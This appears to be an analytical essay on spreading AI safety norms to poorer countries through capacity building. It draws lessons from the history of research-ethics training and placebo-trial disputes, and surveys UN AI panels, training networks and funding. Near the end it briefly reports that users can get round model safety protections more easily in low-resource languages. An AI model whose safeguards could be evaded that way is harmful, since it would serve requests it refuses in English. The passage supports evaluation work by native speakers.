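# Can AI safety norms spread to the Global South through capacity building? Evidence from research ethics

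## What is being taught, and why research ethics is the test case

Capacity building is training, funding and advice meant to let people and institutions do a task for themselves. In AI safety, governments, UN bodies, charities and AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks) now offer it to poorer countries so that officials and researchers there can evaluate and govern AI. The sponsors expect the training to spread norms as well as skills, and then to lead to local institutions that apply those norms. These programmes are too recent to show whether this happens. Research ethics, the rules on how scientists may treat the people they study, went through the same process from about 2000, when American, European and UN funders began training ethicists and helping to set up ethics committees in poorer countries, above all in Africa.

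A norm is a shared expectation about what a responsible actor does, whether or not the law requires it. One norm is that doctors ask patients before enrolling them in an experiment. A far newer and less settled one is that AI companies test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The Global South is a political label for the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, many of which, including India, are north of the equator. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems. These harms range from present ones, such as fraud and disinformation, to loss of control, in which very capable systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. AI governance is the set of laws, bodies and procedures through which societies oversee AI.

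Most people in the Global South do not yet use AI, but their governments are already making policy for it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts adoption above 50% of the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Rules that governments adopt now may therefore be in place before most of the use, and most of the harm, occurs. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. Every strategy heavily emphasised economic development, but they rated six of the thirteen countries low on safety. They judge that safety language,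 where it appears, probably goes beyond what the state can carry out. They acknowledge that official documents are poor evidence of what a regulator actually does. Still, training programmes promise to close this kind of gap between written commitments and working capacity.

### Near-term and structural risks

Much of the disagreement about AI training is over which risks a course should teach. Iluobe and Selvan separate near-term risks from systems already in use, which they call "proximate", from structural ones. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions, and OpenAI has reported attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. Near-term harms like these are easy to see, they often hurt politicians personally, and a national regulator can act on them.

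Structural risks build up more slowly, as AI changes who holds power and who can check it. For example, a handful of states or companies might come to control the most capable systems, or human oversight might weaken as AI advances. No single parliament can deal with either. The two kinds of risk also reinforce each other, since disinformation weakens the democratic accountability that might otherwise restrain concentrated power.

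Discussions of safety in the African documents focus overwhelmingly on near-term risks, while the international literature has a different emphasis. In their international report, Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. They narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harms that the 2025 edition had covered. The Kenyan government's strategy lists data colonialism, labour displacement and the power of platforms. Both documents cover jobs and disinformation, but a course based on the international report would teach noticeably different things from one based on the Kenyan strategy, even if both were called AI safety.

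### One study, from protocol to monitoring

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, is a group that must approve a study on people before it starts. A trial that ran in two Bangkok hospitals from 1996 illustrates what such a committee does, and it was also part of the dispute that led to the training programmes. Thailand's Ministry of Public Health and Mahidol University ran the trial with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The details below come from CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery to Prevent Perinatal HIV Transmission* (1998).

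Review begins with the protocol, the document in which researchers state their question, whom they will enrol and exactly what they will do to them. The Bangkok team wanted to know whether a short, cheap course of the drug zidovudine (AZT) would reduce transmission of HIV from mother to baby. They planned to enrol 392 infected pregnant women and randomly assign each to the drug or a placebo. Women in the drug group would take 300 milligrams twice a day from the 36th week of pregnancy and every three hours during labour. All the women would receive infant formula and advice not to breastfeed. Committees also review the sample size, because a trial too small to answer its question exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge. The team chose 392 to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the transmission rate.

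The committee next reviews the consent form. The Bangkok women agreed in writing, and a committee has to check that people who sign understand the study and agree freely. Makerere University's *Fogarty program develops bioethics expertise in Uganda* raises two difficulties that reviewers in poor settings face: how to explain risk to people with little schooling, and how to avoid undue pressure on someone whose alternative is often no treatment. Committees question researchers about such issues and can require changes before approving a study. For the Bangkok protocol, the hardest question was whether it was ethical to give half the women a dummy pill when an effective treatment already existed elsewhere.

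Committees in Thailand and at CDC both approved the trial. This double review is meant to protect participants from risks the sponsor overlooks, but it works only if the host country's committee can review the trial properly. Glass (2014), who then directed the Fogarty International Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), observed in *Bioethics in research* that many study sites in poorer countries lacked that capacity.

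Oversight continues after approval. A separate monitoring board at NIH, whose members included a senior Thai health official, followed the trial and examined the accumulating results in July 1997 and January 1998. Each extra look at the data increases the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, so the statisticians raised the threshold for a positive result slightly, from the conventional 1.96 to 2.05 on their test. The result was 2.67, well above the threshold. By February 1998, 17 children in the drug group had tested positive for HIV against 35 in the placebo group, an estimated transmission risk of 9.2% against 18.6%. CDC announced in *Short-Course Regimen of AZT Proven Effective in Reducing Perinatal HIV Transmission* (1998) that it and its partners had begun offering the drug to every pregnant woman in a sister trial in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, where some had been on placebo.

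### The dispute over the placebo trials

But doctors had known since 1994 how to prevent many of these infections. A trial in the United States and France had cut transmission by two thirds with a much longer course of the same drug. Mothers took five doses a day from as early as the 14th week of pregnancy and had an intravenous drip during labour, and newborns were treated for six weeks. This became standard care in the United States that year, but it cost about $800, compared with $50 for the short course, and required clinics that most of the affected countries did not have. After a World Health Organization meeting recommended testing something simpler, researchers began 18 trials around the world, 15 of them with a placebo group, according to *Ethics in international health research*, a 2002 article in the organization's *Bulletin*.

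In September 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the advocacy group Public Citizen attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, predicting that they would lead to hundreds of preventable infections in infants. Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, supported their criticism in an editorial, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. She started from equipoise, the principle that researchers may compare two treatments only if they have no good reason to think one is better. Where an effective treatment exists, the comparison group must therefore receive it. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, also promised every participant the "best proven" method. Angell argued that replacing "best" with "local" would let sponsors do in poor countries what they could never do at home. She compared the reasoning to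 that behind the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors watched 412 poor Black men go without treatment for syphilis, partly on the ground that nobody would have treated them anyway. She did not think consent and committee approval settled the matter, because researchers know much more than their subjects and committees vary in how well they defend patients.

The directors of NIH and CDC, which were paying for the studies, replied that women at the trial sites ordinarily received no preventive drug, and that a placebo group would give the fastest and most reliable answer to whether the short course was better than nothing. The Bangkok figures partly support this. In 1993 and 1994, untreated women in the same hospitals had passed on the virus in 24.2% of cases, a higher rate than in the trial's placebo group, so a comparison with past patients would have made a useless drug appear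 to cut transmission by about a quarter. Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics* shows that some AIDS activists also defended the placebo as the only way to learn that the short course worked.

The critics, however, wanted a comparison group that received the long course, not one made up of past patients. In support, Public Citizen's *New England Journal of Medicine Study Proves Mother-Infant HIV Prevention Trials Could Have Been Done Without Placebo* (2000) cites a later Thai trial that gave AZT to every participant. Comparing the two courses shows how much less protection the cheaper short course gives. A health ministry that could not afford the long course mainly needed to know whether the short one worked better than no treatment. Data could not settle the disagreement, which was over what a rich sponsor owes participants in a poor country.

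The disagreement was also about who should decide. Edward Mbidde, who chaired the AIDS research committee of the Uganda Cancer Institute, wrote that the Ugandan studies answered national health needs and had satisfied the country's own ethics committee. He asked who should apply ethical standards in Ugandan conditions if Ugandans could not. In *Introduction*, the opening paper of a collection on the Fogarty programme, Millum, Grady and colleagues (2013) counted 13 letters from 25 authors that the journal printed in response to the critics. Only four of those authors worked at institutions in low- or middle-income countries.

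### The first Fogarty awards

Training offered one camp better scrutiny of foreign-sponsored trials and the other more weight for local judgement. In November 1999 the Fogarty International Center held the first Global Forum on Bioethics in Research, whose participants called for a long-term training initiative, and on 13 March 2000 the center invited applications. *The International Bioethics Education and Career Development Award* (2000) set aside about $1.6 million for five or six grants of up to four years. Universities would use the money to build a graduate curriculum, ideally based on cases, on subjects such as informed consent, international codes, clinical trial design and the role of ethics committees. Scientists, doctors, nurses, committee members, health officials and philosophers from developing countries would study for one to two years, and each had to show that they had a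 post at home where they would teach, advise or do research on ethics.

Fogarty did not fund institutions directly, but expected the people it trained to strengthen their own institutions and governments. Millum and colleagues, who include the director under whom the programme began, write that strengthening ethics committees was never a direct goal and came about through the people trained. The terms assumed that the expertise lay mainly outside developing countries, since Fogarty only encouraged the teaching faculty to consult at least one person from a developing country who knew research or ethics review there. Still, the first awards went to universities in South Africa as well as North America. *Public health and research ethics education* (Kiwanuka, Bajunirwe and colleagues, 2024) lists Johns Hopkins and Case Western Reserve in the United States, the University of Toronto, and the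 South African universities of Cape Town, Pretoria and KwaZulu-Natal. UNESCO, the Wellcome Trust (a British charity) and a European partnership for clinical trials later paid for training or committee support of their own.

AI safety training follows a similar pattern. Its norms also come mostly from rich countries. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are among the governments that nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, but nearly all of its writers with institutional posts hold them in North America or Europe. Sponsors pass the norms on through fellowships and curricula, and they hope this will lead to local bodies, such as a regulator that examines an AI system before a ministry uses it, much as the Thai committee examined the Bangkok protocol. The comparison is weakest on power. An ethics committee can refuse a study in its own hospital, but the companies that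 build the most capable models work elsewhere and seldom need a poorer country's permission.

### What would count as success

Certificates are easy to count, but they measure only the first step. The test for both fields is whether training leaves behind a durable institution, meaning a body with a legal mandate and secure income that keeps making decisions after its founding grant ends. An excellent committee that depends on a single foreign grant does not qualify, nor does a national committee that has a statute and a budget but no longer meets.

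Institutions can fall short by depending on outsiders, either because they cannot continue without outside money, expertise or equipment, or because outsiders set their agenda. Thirteen years into the Fogarty programme, Millum and colleagues still listed the careers of former trainees and the survival of the training centres as open concerns, and wrote that ethics training could not have its full benefit until somebody paid for the committees themselves. Kiwanuka and colleagues warn against relying too much on teachers and mentors from rich countries.

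Poor fit is a separate failing, since a well-funded body can spend its time on the wrong problems. In 2004 the bioethicists Ruth Chadwick and Udo Schüklenk reported complaints from colleagues in developing countries that much of the training was "ideology transfer". Douglas Wassenaar, who ran a Fogarty-funded programme in South Africa, replied that to his knowledge none of these programmes tried to copy the American system, and that they taught people to reason through local dilemmas for themselves. Changing an imported norm is not in itself a failure. In 1979 the physician Carl Taylor asked whether individual consent was only a façade in places where community leaders made such decisions. Researchers later began seeking individual consent while also respecting the permission of community or tribal leaders. This is localization, in which local actors rework an imported norm to fit their own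 beliefs and needs.

The last failing is paper compliance, in which a country adopts the required laws, bodies or forms without the practice they stand for. Sociologists call this gap decoupling. Millum and colleagues repeat a warning from a review of Asian research ethics that countries might adopt international standards "in name only" if outsiders imposed them without thought. Iluobe and Selvan have a similar suspicion about AI strategies in Africa. Paper compliance is the hardest of these failings to detect from a distance, because a committee that approves every protocol unread can have the same statutes as one that reads them all.

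## How training is meant to turn into institutions

Sponsors of training programmes seldom write out all their assumptions. They assume that people will complete the curriculum and then take up posts where they can use it, in a body with formal authority to make decisions. They also assume that this body will find income that outlasts its founding grant, and that its decisions will change what researchers or companies do. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, once planned in a similar order to make developing countries self-reliant in science. According to the STEPS Centre's *UNESCO Regional Centres for Science and Technology*, it meant to train scientific and technical workers, then build up national science institutions, and finally run research programmes on natural resources and industry.

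### Where the chain can break

Suppose a health ministry wants to buy software that reads chest X-rays, and a foreign sponsor offers to train officials to check such systems before purchase.

The course may teach the wrong skills. These officials need to know how to compare the vendor's error rate with the rate on patients from their own clinics, so a course on testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities would be of little use to them. The sponsor usually chooses the syllabus, but the ministry deals with the consequences if it does not fit.

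A suitable course can still reach the wrong people, because applicants who speak the sponsor's language and can leave work for a year may not be the ones who will do the checking. Short workshops also tend to teach the vocabulary of review faster than the skill of reviewing, which takes practice on real cases.

Graduates then need jobs where they can use their training. Those who learn the most also become the most attractive to employers abroad and private firms at home, and those who return may go back to full-time clinical jobs that leave no time for anything else. The Fogarty International Center tried to address this by requiring trainees to show that they had a post at home, but a promised post does not guarantee time to do the work.

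If the ministry's new review unit has no mandate, it can only advise, and the purchasing department can ignore it. A vague mandate also weakens the unit, because a vendor that fails in one office can try another. A grant may pay for the secretary and the office for four years, after which the government must put the unit in its budget or the unit must charge for reviews. Fees can keep it running, but they make it financially dependent on the people it judges.

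Finally, the reviewers' decisions have to change what the ministry and hospitals do. The ministry may sign the contract before the review is finished, or hospitals may ignore the conditions of approval, and nobody will find out unless someone visits the hospitals.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a programme trains 100 people and 0.8 of them stay in the country, which leaves 80. Of these, 0.5 get a relevant post, which leaves 40. Of those posts, 0.4 are in a body with a mandate, which leaves 16. Half of those bodies still have funding after the grant ends. If the trained people are spread evenly among them, 8 remain:

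100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 8

These 8 people work in bodies that have survived, whether or not those bodies' decisions affect anyone's conduct. If half the bodies had no such effect, the number would fall to 4.

Doubling the intake to 200 trainees gives 16 people instead of 8, and so does keeping the intake at 100 and raising the mandate link from 0.4 to 0.8. The larger intake requires another hundred scholarships, while the stronger mandate requires lawyers' time and political effort. A sponsor that counts certificates would report twice as much success in the first case and no change in the second.

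Strengthening some links would raise the total more than strengthening others. The total would rise from 8 to 10 if everyone stayed in the country, but to 20 if every relevant post were in a body with a mandate. Where a sponsor should spend its next dollar therefore depends on which link is weakest and what it costs to strengthen.

Eight trained people might all sit on one committee, or each might be the only trained member of a different one. A lone trained reviewer may find it hard to delay a senior professor's study, so a programme might do better to train five people from one hospital than one from each of five.

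### Why the links are not independent

Multiplying the fractions gives the correct share of people who got through every stage, because each fraction covers only the people who got through the previous one. It gives a wrong forecast when someone changes one fraction and assumes the others will stay the same.

If the country has only 40 relevant posts, doubling the intake leaves 160 trained people in the country competing for the same 40 jobs, and 8 remain at the end, as before. New laws can also fail to raise the total. If parliament gives twice as many bodies a mandate but the treasury can fund no more of them than before, the funded share drops from 0.5 to 0.25 and the total is again 8.

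The links can also strengthen one another. A committee with the legal power to refuse a study has a reason to hire trained reviewers, and the prospect of those jobs gives people a reason to stay. If raising the mandate link to 0.8 also raised each of the other three by 0.1, about 26 people would result rather than 16. Authority and jobs can therefore come first, with trained people following.

In *Looking Like a State*, a paper on why development aid so often fails to make governments more capable, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) explain why training alone has limited effect. What front-line workers do depends less on their talents than on their organisation's incentives and expectations, which in turn depend on the wider system that funds and judges the organisation. In 1996, researchers surveying rural schools in several Indian states found 48% of teachers absent. From 2001, a national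 programme expanded school budgets and hired and trained teachers, and enrolment rose. When researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48%. The programme apparently did not improve teacher attendance, though two surveys cannot show what absence would have been without it.

### Why governments create the bodies at all

In the chain described so far, trained people create institutions. Finnemore (1993), a political scientist, argued in *International organizations as teachers of norms* that states also create them because international norms define what a proper state has. Scholars usually explain a new state body by a need inside the country, which a domestic group persuades the government to meet. Finnemore studied science-policy bodies, the government offices that plan and coordinate research. UNESCO taught governments that directing science was part of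 a state's job, and they set up such offices whether or not they had much science to direct.

Davis (1983), in *L'UNESCO et la promotion des politiques scientifiques nationales en Afrique sub-saharienne, 1960-1979*, traced this teaching in about 45 reports by UNESCO advisers. The advisers' missions went to some 28 states and regional organisations in tropical Africa between 1963 and 1979. In their reports, the advisers typically denied that UNESCO had a standard model, but Davis found one behind its advice. Davis also wrote that science-policy institutions in poorer countries were often created in name only.

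Davis gives three reasons why the bodies spread. The first was UNESCO's ambition. Seventeen African states joined in 1960, bringing new demands for help, and a proposal for a separate UN science agency soon threatened UNESCO's role in science. Its science budget then rose by half. The second was that its model offered governments a way to plan and manage development from the centre. The third was the relationship between donors and the governments that relied on them. The need was also real, since African research was growing quickly in the 1960s and Davis links some governments' interest in planning to that growth. But in 1963 the American delegate was already asking what results would come from advisory missions and regional conferences with such broad aims.

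Political scientists distinguish four routes by which a policy spreads from one country to another. In coercion, a stronger party penalises a country for refusing the policy. Research ethics has a mild form of this, outside demand, in which funders, journals or foreign regulators require approval from an ethics committee, which gives the committee work and authority. In competition, a government adopts a rule for fear of losing business to its neighbours, perhaps drug trials in the case of research ethics and data centres in the case of AI. In learning, officials study results elsewhere and conclude that the policy works. In emulation, they copy respected states because modern states are expected to have the policy, without checking whether it works.

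Training programmes are described as learning, but Finnemore's account of UNESCO is closer to emulation, and Davis adds some of the pressure that comes with aid. The route matters later because a committee that exists only at a funder's insistence may stop meeting when the funder leaves, whereas officials who value a committee's results have a reason to defend it. The routes are hard to tell apart in practice. If a minister founds an ethics committee after a workshop, a foreign grant and a neighbouring country's example, the decision could be evidence of learning, aid pressure and emulation at once.

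### How a norm gathers speed

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, argue that norms spread in three stages, each driven by different forces. In the first, emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade some states to adopt a new standard. If enough states adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which other governments follow because they want legitimacy, wish to conform or care about their reputation. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

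Their main example is votes for women. The campaign began in the United States in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries, about a third of those that then existed, to grant women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. About 60 countries, again roughly a third, supported it by May 1997, and 124 did by December.

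The one-third threshold is a pattern in past cases and may not hold in new ones. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that scholars have not explained why norms reach a tipping point or how to predict when they will, and many norms never reach one. It also matters which states adopt a norm, because some norms cannot achieve their purpose without particular states. A ban on land mines, for example, needs the countries that manufacture them. By the same reasoning, a norm that companies must test powerful AI models before release will not work unless the countries where those companies operate adopt it, however many others endorse it.

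The content of a norm also seems to matter. Finnemore and Sikkink report the hypothesis that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the path from cause to harm is short. The placebo dispute met both conditions, since infants acquired a deadly infection during a trial. Near-term AI harms sometimes come close to meeting them, as when an altered recording sets off violence. The gradual concentration of power in a few companies has a long causal path and no obvious victim at any one time, so norms about structural risks may be harder to spread through a course, even if it is taught well.

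Their account does give training an important role. They write that professional education passes on values as well as technique, so doctors learn to put life first and economists learn to ask for measurable benefits. Ecologists who wanted governments to clean up the Mediterranean persuaded several to create new agencies and staff them with other ecologists. Sponsors hope for nearly the same sequence, but these ecologists already had governments' attention. Professional values can also block a norm. Economists at the World Bank resisted projects to meet basic needs partly because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

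The role of training may therefore change over time. Early on, it can produce the campaigners without whom a government would not act. Once a cascade is under way, governments may create bodies that few people in the country asked for, and training is then needed to staff them.

### What happens to a norm when it arrives

In these accounts, ideas mostly flow from those who hold a norm to those who lack it. Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, objected that this view treats the receiving side as pupils and its existing beliefs as obstacles. He proposed localization instead, in which local actors adapt a foreign idea to fit. They may frame it in familiar terms, graft it onto an older norm or prune the parts that clash with local practice. He took the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, who found that rulers there had borrowed Hindu ideas of kingship because these raised their standing,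 but kept older beliefs about a ruler's spiritual energy.

Acharya tested the concept on two proposals to change the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), founded in 1967. Around the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union, Canada and Australia proposed security cooperation on a European model. ASEAN members at first feared this would threaten their own way of doing things, but they reworked the idea, began formal security talks among themselves and formed the core of a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. A proposal in the late 1990s to loosen the group's rule against interfering in members' internal affairs produced only some weak policy instruments.

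Acharya argues that the outcomes differed because ASEAN could fit security talks into its existing practice, while the later proposal went against a norm central to its identity. Outside power does not explain the difference. The United States initially rejected the security proposal, while the later one was closer to the policies of powerful states and was made in response to a severe economic crisis. Two cases from one organisation cannot show how general this pattern is, and whether a norm fits is easier to judge after the fact than before.

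He does name conditions that observers could look for in advance. Localization is more likely where strong local norms already exist, where the borrowed idea raises the authority of those who adopt it, and where credible insiders promote it. Audiences must see these insiders as upholding local values rather than acting for outsiders. This is a problem for training programmes, because the foreign fellowship that makes someone an expert can also make them look like a foreign representative.

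Foreign norms do sometimes replace local beliefs altogether, which Acharya calls displacement. The campaign against foot-binding in China at the turn of the twentieth century succeeded because Chinese reformers were already trying to improve women's status to strengthen the nation. In Kenya in the 1930s, a campaign against female genital cutting failed because nationalists had made the practice a mark of their culture. Both outcomes depended on debates that local people were already having.

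Poorer countries also write their own rules. Acharya's later paper, *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders*, describes how weaker states create norms to protect their autonomy from stronger ones. Its main case is the resistance of newly independent countries to Cold War alliances. Kenya's concern with data colonialism may be an example in AI policy. A sponsor that judged a strategy by how closely it matched the international template would count a locally created rule as a failure to learn.

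Any departure from a norm could be called localization, however. Acharya requires that pruning leave the norm's core attributes intact. Asking for a community leader's permission as well as each participant's consent adds to the imported rule, but accepting the leader's permission instead removes the part that protects the individual. Yet people in the importing country may disagree with the sponsor about which attributes are core, and whoever decides that largely settles whether a change counts as localization.

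### Form without practice

A committee may also adopt the rule word for word while conduct stays the same. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why this can be sensible for an organisation. They were thinking mainly of bodies such as American schools and hospitals, whose results are hard for outsiders to judge. These bodies win trust and money by having the structure that society expects, with the right departments and qualified staff. But the expected rules are general, and following them strictly would interfere with daily work, which is full of particular cases. Organisations respond by decoupling the two, keeping the formal structure for outsiders to see and letting staff work out the rest informally.

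Decoupling lasts because few people have an interest in looking closely. Managers delegate work to professionals without inspecting it, set vague goals and avoid collecting data on results. Accrediting agencies and boards accept credentials at face value. Ethics committees can escape scrutiny in the same way, because their main result is preventing harm, which is hard to observe. Having trained staff does not by itself prevent decoupling, since hiring professionals is one way organisations avoid inspection.

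Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations with the approved structure will attract resources and survive regardless of how well they work, so an institution's survival may not show that capacity building succeeded. To tell whether an ethics committee works, an observer would need to know how often it sent protocols back for changes and whether anyone visited a study after it was approved.

They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do more harm than good overall, and they thought that people who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed. An ethics committee that keeps poor minutes may still protect participants by telephoning a researcher. Their essay proposed ideas for others to test and included no measurements.

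Pritchett and colleagues apply the idea to poor states and judge it more harshly. They use the term isomorphic mimicry for copying successful forms without their function, and they blame donors for rewarding it. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission to restore order after a period of violence built a courthouse and a jail that cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while 800 cases waited and magistrates rarely visited.

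Mozambique is a milder case. It passed new budget laws and installed a modern system for tracking public money, and by donors' criteria its financial management was better than that of every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. Its average grade was B for laws and formal changes but C for putting them into practice. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. Even so, money moved through the new system more efficiently than before, so importing the form of a modern system did bring some of its function.

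Pritchett and colleagues also estimate how slowly state capability grows. On one index of government effectiveness, scaled so that Somalia scores 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008. Even if it had started at 1 at independence sixty years earlier, it would have gained only 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year. At that rate, it would take another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. For the fifteen weakest countries, the average across three indices was 672 years. These estimates assume that countries keep improving at their past rate, and the scores rest on subjective assessments. Still, the calculation suggests why a four-year grant will seldom visibly improve government, which leaves sponsors to count laws passed and offices opened.

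Donors can make matters worse by asking a new body to do too much too early, which Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. A new AI office with six staff might work well if it began by checking one kind of hospital software. If its founding law required it to audit every automated system in government, it would probably fail in public, which could discredit the office and the people trying to learn the job.

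### What each theory predicts

Ten years after a training programme, its founding grant has usually ended and its graduates have had time to reach senior posts. Several of the theories predict that a country will have an ethics committee or an AI office by then, but they differ on why it exists, how closely it resembles the foreign model and what work it does.

| Theory | What one would observe ten years after the training |
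|---|---|
| Teaching and emulation (Finnemore) | Similar bodies in countries with very different amounts of research or AI use, founded soon after international missions or conferences |
| Stages of a norm (Finnemore and Sikkink) | Adoption only where local campaigners are strong, until about a third of states have joined; rapid adoption with little local pressure after that |
| Coercion | Bodies that are busy while funders or regulators demand their approval, and idle when the demand stops |
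| Competition | Adoption in clusters, among countries that seek the same trials or investment |
| Learning | Governments keep the versions that worked elsewhere and drop those that failed |
| Localization (Acharya) | Rules that differ from the foreign model, with local advocates who can explain why and the core protection still in place |
| Decoupling (Meyer and Rowan) | Bodies that survive, employ qualified staff and collect little information on results |
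| Isomorphic mimicry (Pritchett and colleagues) | High marks for laws and structures, low marks for their use, and donors who go on paying |

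## Who offers AI safety and governance training, and on what terms

Poorer countries can now get AI training or advice from the UN, China, India, Britain, Canada and several smaller sponsors. Charities also run AI safety fellowships, mainly for individuals. Most of the official programs teach people both to use AI, such as drafting government letters with a chatbot, and to check it, such as testing X-ray software before a ministry buys it. Sponsors tend to call both capacity building, so a large number of trainees may include very few who could review a system.

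### The UN track

The UN has set up a scientific panel, a yearly meeting of governments and a network of training centres, and its Secretary-General has proposed a fund. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) records a session at India's AI summit in February, where Seydina Moussa Ndiaye of Senegal, who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, explained that the scientific panel supplies evidence and the meeting gives governments a place to discuss it. The network, he said, should ensure that every country understands AI well enough to take part.

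The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the South Centre (2026), a research organisation run jointly by developing countries. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports more than 2,600 candidates. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The panel assesses evidence, including on capacity building, but does not train people or set rules. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels lose authority when they fail to balance scientific credibility and political legitimacy.

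The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. According to Secretary-General António Guterres, it was the first discussion of AI anywhere for 111 of the participating countries (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, will also last two days. Governments can present their views at these meetings, but they have to get training elsewhere.

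The Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building opened in Geneva the day before the Dialogue. Saudi Arabia and Kenya first called for it. Each government nominates one or more institutions, usually a university or research centre. Fourteen countries had done so by February, and institutions from twelve countries and the African Union signed a cooperation framework at the launch. Sources differ on the size of the network. *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026), by the Chinese member, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, gives 19 countries and nearly 30 centres. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) gives 19 "countries and organizations", and the German member, HIIG (2026), gives more than 20 countries. The number of countries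 is probably about twenty.

Each member fills in an "offer sheet" listing the services it can provide, and members pool expertise, computing capacity, datasets and training material. The content therefore depends largely on what the stronger centres are ready to offer, at least until the members write their planned joint curriculum. The Fudan centre also led the planning of the interim secretariat and the drafting of the operating rules. HIIG, a Berlin institute nominated by the German foreign office, trains local experts to assess for themselves how AI applications affect the public, and partners from the region moderate the process. This training gives a centre a skill it can use independently, whereas a centre that borrows a dataset may need to borrow again.

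Mehdi Snene, a UN official who helped set up the network, wants it to produce measurable projects and warned against networking for its own sake (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *AI capacity building must turn global cooperation into measurable impact*, 2026).

### The fund and its money

In February 2026 Guterres asked for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (UN India). "Our target is $3 billion," he told the New Delhi summit, adding that this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). The first Fogarty round set aside about $1.6 million. The comparison is loose, since Fogarty paid for teaching and the new fund would also pay for data and computing power. But it shows how much more a sponsor must raise when capacity building includes hardware.

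Guterres had already described ways to raise and spend the money. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists bonds that donors would repay later, debt relief for governments that spend the savings on AI, and voluntary contributions from digital-asset exchanges. The fund could release grants only as recipients reach outcomes set in advance. This rule would reward durable institutions if the outcome were, say, a review office still working three years later, but not if it were the number of people trained.

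Guterres was still presenting the fund as a proposal at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, five weeks before he was due to leave office. Participants called on governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that appeal and a proposal for shared regional pools of AI chips, but no pledge to either. In July, the South Centre (2026) had told the Geneva Dialogue that governments needed to back their commitments with financing and measurable progress.

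### What the UN panel found about capacity

On the eve of the Bridgetown summit, the scientific panel published a brief on capacity building. Its main conclusion was that a country can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel described three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building one's own. The results of each route depend on investment in data, computing, skills, ways of working and institutions. Data and the rules for managing it can serve the most later projects, yet they attract the least investment. The panel thought that a country could adapt an open language model at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

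The panel also found that AI applications built for one task had already delivered documented benefits in health and agriculture, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. But models perform much worse in many languages that have little training data, and in some of them users can get round the safety protections more easily, so a request that a model would refuse in English may succeed. The panel therefore stressed working with native speakers to make evaluation sets, which are collections of test questions that show how a system performs in a given language and setting.

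Translation alone can miss safety problems. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at the New Delhi summit (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). When a pregnant woman's waters break, the local phrase she might use translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss a medical emergency. A midwife who speaks the language would think of this phrase, but a tester in London or San Francisco probably would not. Local reviewers can therefore produce safety evidence that developers lack, without a frontier model or a large computing budget.

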